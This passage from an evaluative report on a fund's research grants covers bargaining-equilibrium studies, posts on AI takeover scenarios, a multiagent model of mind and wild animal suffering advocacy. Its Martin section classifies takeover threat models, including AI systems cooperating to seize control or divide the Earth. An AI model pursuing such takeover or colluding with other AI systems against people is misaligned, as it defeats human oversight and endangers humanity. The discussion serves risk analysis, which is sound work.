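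The group's later paper, *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2025), turned to bargaining. It studied a game in which two players divide five, six or seven items of three types. Each player values the whole collection at 10, but neither knows how much the other values each type. Each has a private outside offer to fall back on if the talks fail, and may reveal whether it is worth more than 5. The players take turns making offers for up to five rounds, and each round of delay reduces the payoffs by 1%.

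The main question was which equilibrium to train new strategies against. A Nash equilibrium may depend on an empty threat, such as threatening to reject an offer that is better than the fallback. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring equilibrium play in every self-contained later part of the game, including parts the players never expect to reach.

The researchers also had to limit the size of the tree. Adding each new strategy at every decision point would have produced as many as 3,000 or 4,000 decision points after only five rounds of training. Instead, they added it at a fixed number of points for each player in each round, favouring those where it seemed to gain most. Four or eight points worked best, because with fewer the model covered too little of the game, and with more each path received too few simulations.

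The team ran 25 trials for each setting and measured regret, defined here as the total players could gain if each changed strategy alone. With four or eight points, training against subgame-perfect equilibria brought regret close to zero faster than training against ordinary Nash equilibria. When the team used Nash equilibria to judge the resulting models, the p-values were 0.007 for four points and 0.006 for eight, so chance would rarely produce such large differences. The advantage was less consistent at other settings.

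This is useful progress on the method, but it is still some way from preventing failed bargains. The main results are about how quickly the method approaches equilibrium, not how often the players fail to reach a deal. Subgame perfection rules out empty threats, but not threats that an AI system has bound itself to carry out.

The team published its code, including the bargaining game, as the managers had hoped. Wellman also worked with researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Waterloo on *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lanctot et al., 2023). The researchers used the same basic method to train agents for a similar negotiation game and tested them with human partners. When paired with people, the best agents produced about as much combined value as pairs of people did. They also did about as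 well on a score that multiplies the two sides' gains, and so penalises one-sided deals.

The Michigan group's more recent work suggests that stricter kinds of equilibrium do not always help. In *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026) tried equilibria in which players must also hold consistent beliefs about what they cannot see. Training against these equilibria was not clearly better than training against ordinary Nash equilibria in the bargaining game, but it worked better in a variant of the card game Goofspiel. The researchers suggest that the bargaining model had less hidden information to reason about, because much of it disappears once players reveal their signals. They credit only the National Science Foundation, not the grant.

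### Martin on AI catastrophes

Samuel Martin received £12,000 in July 2021 for three months of research and then two renewals of £24,000 for six months each. He was to connect research on the safety of multi-agent systems to concrete scenarios of existential catastrophe. Several research agendas already aimed to make interactions among AI systems safe, but the managers thought it was unclear which failures these agendas would prevent and what success would look like. They considered Martin a good fit because of his background in multi-agent reinforcement learning and his experience with graphical modelling. They also hoped the project would help him choose a direction for his doctorate.

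In its review of 2021, the Center on Long-Term Risk credits the grant with three posts: *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, *Investigating AI Takeover Scenarios* and *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*. All three appeared in September 2021, within ten weeks of the first payment. They are about AI takeover, in which AI systems whose goals people would reject come to make the most important decisions about the future.

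*Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* sorts seven scenarios from other researchers by three variables: whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, whether one system or many take over, and how alignment fails. In an outer alignment failure, developers train a system on an objective that does not capture what people want. In an inner alignment failure, the system ends up with a goal different from its training objective.

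| Scenario | Speed | Systems taking over | Alignment failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Fast | One | Outer or inner |
| Flash economy | Fast | Many | Outer |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Slow | Many | Outer |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Slow | Many | Outer |
| Production Web | Slow | Many | Outer |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Slow | Many | Inner |
| Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage | Slow | One | Outer or inner |

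Three of the scenarios have the same entries in every column but differ in how far the training objective departs from what people want. In part 1 of "What failure looks like", AI systems pursue fairly good measures of human welfare, and people gradually lose control but may survive. In "Production Web", the systems maximise output and eventually use up resources that people need to live.

*Investigating AI Takeover Scenarios* adds the social conditions behind each outcome. In a fast scenario, people may have no time to react. A slow scenario assumes stronger competitive pressure to explain why people keep deploying dangerous systems for years, often after smaller accidents. But the AI systems in a slow scenario need less extraordinary abilities to take over, because people have already given them a large role in the economy. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* addresses the question of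 speed.

Five of the seven scenarios involve many AI systems, but the main danger in each is that the systems' goals conflict with people's, not that the systems fight one another. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* explicitly leaves the effects of cooperation and conflict between AI systems for a later post. The managers therefore got a clearer list of possible catastrophes, but no account of which multi-agent research might prevent each one.

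Where relations between AI systems do come up, cooperation can be bad for people. In "Flash economy", groups of AI systems avoid conflict by agreeing to divide the Earth and the space above it, and humanity still dies out. In part 2 of "What failure looks like", AI systems that are good at cooperating can pool their abilities and take control sooner. This is awkward for a fund that supports cooperative AI, because AI systems that get better at making agreements with one another may be less likely to fight but more able to act together against people.

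Martin came closer to the funded question a year later. Martin's posts on LessWrong include three from 14 September 2022 about conflict between AGIs (artificial general intelligences, or AI systems with broad abilities comparable to a person's). They cover when such systems would come into conflict, when technical work to reduce the conflict would make a difference, and when it is enough for AI systems to try to do what their operators intend. The posts appeared within the fifteen months that the grant covered, but too late for CLR's review of 2021 to credit them.

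In January 2023 the fund paid Martin another £26,000 for research on the proposal "Linking Current Multiagent AI research to S-risk scenarios". The renewed support suggests that the managers valued his work, and the title suggests that they thought the link still needed to be made. Martin later moved towards AI governance and describes himself as a researcher in that field with Polaris Ventures, a grantmaking organisation. His later posts include an analysis of global governance strategies (December 2024) and a piece on the balance between attack and defence in a world with several AI powers (July 2025).

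## Research grants on models of the mind and wild animal suffering

In January 2020 the fund paid Kaj Sotala to study the human mind as a collection of parts, and in August it paid a charity called Animal Ethics to draw more attention to the suffering of wild animals. These two grants, out of twelve, totaled $97,492 and had little to do with conflict between AI systems. The managers made the first mainly because they trusted Sotala as a researcher. The case for the second depended on a tentative theory about how people's moral attitudes change.

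### Sotala on minds with many parts

Sotala received €45,000 ($50,083) to extend a sequence of posts on LessWrong and to turn its ideas into academic papers and conference talks. In the sequence, *Multiagent Models of Mind*, Sotala challenges the treatment of a person as a single agent with one set of beliefs and goals. The opening post, *Sequence introduction* (2019), describes this as a leaky abstraction, a programmer's term for a simplification that fails when the details it hides matter.

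He instead describes the mind as many subagents, or subsystems with partly separate goals. They share information through consciousness and compete to influence what enters it. On this view, people procrastinate because their subagents disagree about what to do. A person can change a habit if the mind as a whole thinks the new behaviour is probably better, no influential subagent strongly expects it to go badly, and the person has enough slack in life to consider it.

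Sotala added six posts on insight meditation in May and June 2020. One of them tries to explain why people suffer, starting from predictive processing. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, and a wrong prediction produces an error signal. The brain can reduce the error by revising its picture of the world or by acting to make the prediction come true.

If an experimenter shows a face to one eye and a house to the other, people see the face for a while, then the house, then the face again. Each interpretation fits the input from one eye and conflicts with the input from the other, so the brain cannot settle on either one.

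Sotala thinks craving creates a similar conflict. By craving he means the urge to have pleasant feelings and avoid unpleasant ones, and he suggests that it works by giving the brain a prediction of the desired outcome. Suppose someone has broken an important promise to a friend. One craving produces the prediction "I will stop feeling guilty", and another produces the prediction that nobody will be angry. Confessing would relieve the guilt but anger the friend, while staying silent would avoid the anger but leave the guilt. If no plan satisfies both cravings, the person goes back and forth between confessing and staying silent, and both seem unacceptable.

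With physical pain, craving conflicts with the senses. A sore muscle hurts, while craving supplies the prediction that nothing hurts. Imagining a painkiller doesn't resolve the conflict, because the muscle still hurts, but walking to the medicine cabinet might.

This explains the conflict but not the suffering, since it isn't unpleasant to see a face and a house alternate. Sotala recognizes this and adds another assumption, that when craving resists experience, the brain generates a signal of dissatisfaction. The signal gets stronger as the conflict grows, and the brain learns from it to avoid similar situations. In the next post, *From self to craving* (2020), he restates the conclusion that craving creates suffering by resisting reality.

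The theory depends mostly on that assumption. The comparison with vision shows why a mind might fail to settle, but a theory of suffering also has to explain why some of these failures hurt, and Sotala just assumes that they do. He has some evidence that pain need not cause suffering. People on morphine may report that they still feel pain but no longer mind it, and some meditators find that pain bothers them less when they turn their attention towards it. This fits his theory, but it would also fit any other theory that treats pain and the distress it causes as separate processes. Sotala presents the model as a promising analogy and doubts that craving works exactly this way.

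If Sotala is roughly right, people could pursue their goals with less suffering. Craving may keep someone away from the dentist because even thinking about the visit is unpleasant. A person with less craving would still expect discomfort but could go anyway for the benefits. He also sees a danger in reducing craving, because expert meditators have ignored extreme pain when they should have seen a doctor.

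The theory could matter for s-risks if it helped people work out which artificial minds would suffer, or how to build minds that pursue goals without suffering. Sotala compares craving to a safety system that overrides a robot's other decisions, but he doesn't ask whether a machine could suffer.

### Why the managers backed Sotala

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the managers also considered the work "only indirectly relevant to s-risks and longtermism", though they noted that some of it concerned cooperation and the nature of suffering. (Longtermism is the view that people should give great weight to the far future.) The managers meant to support Sotala's research in general more than this particular project. He had co-authored *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, which they regarded as a seminal paper on s-risks, and LessWrong readers had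 responded well to the sequence.

The managers preferred a grant to a job because Sotala's research was distinct from CLR's priorities. This is a good reason for CLR not to employ him but a weaker one for the fund to pay him, since the fund also aimed to reduce s-risks. The sequence began as research for CLR's predecessor, the Foundational Research Institute, which Sotala credits in *Sequence introduction*. He was working independently by 2020, so the grant did not break the fund's rule against paying for CLR's own projects, but it used donors' money to continue a project that the institute had supported.

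The managers thought the planned academic publications would be particularly valuable. In its review of 2020, the Center on Long-Term Risk credits Sotala with expanding the sequence but mentions no academic paper. The review came less than a year after the payment, so a paper could have appeared later.

Sotala also planned a post on the game theory of cooperation, a topic closer to CLR's interests. He wanted to discuss how people with sharply different values could work together on existential risk, even though some of their subagents might push them to attack anyone with the "wrong" beliefs. None of the 22 titles in the sequence's index matches this plan. The index includes some brief thoughts on AI takeover, but Sotala published them in December 2023, almost four years after the grant.

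### Bringing wild animal suffering into the mainstream

Many wild animals starve, fall ill, carry parasites or die in extreme weather. Animal Ethics, a charity in Oakland, California, wants people to see this as a problem they should try to solve. The fund gave the charity $47,409 for "mainstreaming" research on wild animal suffering, which meant persuading more academics to study it and more animal advocates to take it up.

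The charity hoped to establish an academic field called welfare biology. Ecologists study wild animals but seldom their welfare, while animal welfare scientists have mostly studied animals in captivity. Welfare biology would combine their expertise. In *Welfare biology*, Animal Ethics argues that nobody has made a serious attempt to solve the problem of wild animal suffering, and that research could make it easier to tackle.

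In its *2020 Activities Plan*, the charity Animal Ethics said it would pay university researchers to study subjects such as forest fires and stranded whales. It chose subjects that scientists and the public already found interesting, partly because these seemed likely to lead to more research. It also planned a free video course and a book for advocates, some of whom thought wild animal suffering was intractable.

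The fund was interested in careful work on wild animal suffering because its managers tentatively believed it could have a lasting effect on people's moral attitudes. They especially valued the habit of "identifying problems as problems", even when a problem is inconvenient and difficult to address. People with this habit might also take the suffering of artificial minds seriously before powerful AI makes such suffering possible on a vast scale.

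The managers had also noticed that several people in the s-risk community had built an activist identity around wild animal suffering. Supporting that cause might therefore bring more people into work on s-risks. But people who care deeply about suffering may simply find both causes attractive, in which case promoting one would do little for the other.

The managers were unsure how important it was to expand the cause, for either reason. The new attitudes would have to outlast the campaign, extend from animals to machines, and influence the people who make decisions about AI. CLR's report on the grant offers no evidence for any of these steps. But moral attitudes could affect many kinds of s-risk, including some that nobody has foreseen, whereas research on bargaining helps only if bargaining turns out to be the problem.

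Careless advocacy could also do harm. Someone who believes that most wild animals live badly might conclude that destroying their habitats would reduce suffering. The managers cited blanket support for destroying rainforests as an example of this risk, but they thought Animal Ethics understood the danger and presented the subject responsibly.

The managers knew the leaders of Animal Ethics fairly well and trusted them, but because of the grant's size they did not investigate the charity very thoroughly. The grant was two-thirds larger than Rory Svarc's scholarship, which the fund paid on the same day. CLR published an estimate of the hours that Svarc's scholarship would free, but it did not name a publication or event that the Animal Ethics grant should produce. The managers promised to investigate whether such work was "robustly valuable by our lights" before considering another grant.

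### The earlier grant to Wild Animal Initiative

The managers had been more sceptical in September 2019, when the fund gave $39,200 to Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that studies how to improve wild animals' lives. The money was for research on a longtermist approach to the subject. The managers wanted to know whether such improvements were feasible, would last, and could be reversed if they went wrong. But they thought the proposal's ideas about the long term were underdeveloped and some of its expectations too optimistic.

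They wrote that research on wild animal welfare did not contribute to the fund's main priorities, although it might increase concern for preventing suffering. They added that they might make no more grants in the area, and that they had approved this one partly because the fund had so much money available.

Eleven months later, the managers made a 21% larger grant to Animal Ethics. The reason may have been that Wild Animal Initiative mainly proposed to study how to help animals, while Animal Ethics would try to change attitudes, which the managers had seen in 2019 as the main benefit of such work. But CLR's report on the later grant does not mention the earlier doubts about the whole area. The fund still had plenty of money, which made a speculative grant easier to afford, though it could also have kept the money for something closer to its mission.

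In September 2018 the fund gave $26,000 to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, for two surveys, one on public attitudes to reducing wild animal suffering and the other on the moral views of effective altruists. The managers thought the first survey less valuable, but they already described wild animal suffering as a cause to which they were "very sympathetic".

CLR completed a brief investigation of moral circle expansion in 2020, according to its annual review. This may have been the review the managers promised, but CLR did not report any findings. The fund has not made a second grant to Animal Ethics. It returned to wild animal suffering in November 2022, after all the managers from 2020 had left. It gave Gary O'Brien £8,000 to teach less and spend more time researching long-term wild animal suffering, and Asher Soryl $7,000 to study the ethics of panspermia, the spread of life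 between planets. Both had worked on Animal Ethics' *Establishing a research field in natural sciences* (2020), a study of how new academic fields form.

### What Animal Ethics published

Around the time of the grant, Animal Ethics produced a course of 28 videos, a 222-page book and two studies of scientists' attitudes, according to its review of 2020. The charity also paid for a review of more than 400 publications on how forest fires harm animals and how people can help them. Animal Ethics' *The Year in review 2021* adds a report on animals in cities, articles on whether invertebrates are sentient, and interviews with 18 experts about animal advocacy in China. The research on fires also became a paper in the *European Journal of Ecology*. For 2022 the charity planned more work on natural disasters, vaccination and longtermism.

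One of the studies of scientists' attitudes, *Surveying attitudes toward helping wild animals among scientists and students* (2020), tested whether academics would accept welfare biology. The researchers described three imaginary projects: a vaccine against a painful disease, urban planning that considers wild animals' welfare, and help for animals in extreme weather. Scholars rated, on a five-point scale, whether each project would produce useful knowledge and whether colleagues and university departments would support it. Students answered similar questions.

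Support ranged from just over 60% to more than 90%, depending on the question. The urban project was the most popular on almost every measure. The weather project drew the most objections to the idea of helping wild animals, such as that people should not intervene in nature. Yet respondents thought university departments were most likely to support it. They saw lack of funding as the main obstacle to all three projects.

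These results are weak evidence about scientists in general. The team emailed 3,905 scholars and received 111 completed surveys, a response rate of 2.8%. About a quarter of the surveys came from Colombia, where scholars were five times as likely to reply as those in the United States. The team also recruited 226 students through volunteers at universities. It acknowledged that people sympathetic to wild animals were probably more likely to answer, and tried to correct for this by asking respondents what their colleagues would think, but the same self-selected people answered those questions. The survey is better evidence that some scientists are interested, which may be enough to start a small field.

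Animal Ethics published the survey in March 2020, nearly five months before the grant, so the fund cannot take credit for it. Animal Ethics thanked Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal charities, for funding the survey. Animal Charity Evaluators also funded the study of how academic fields form. Animal Ethics had planned the video course, the book and the forest fire research before the fund's money arrived.

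Neither of Animal Ethics' annual reviews mentions CLR or EAF, and CLR's review of 2020 names a post by Wild Animal Initiative but nothing by Animal Ethics. The grant therefore has no credited output. It may still have made a difference. Animal Ethics described its work at the end of 2020 as "severely funding-constrained", and the money could have paid for outreach or helped finish projects already under way.
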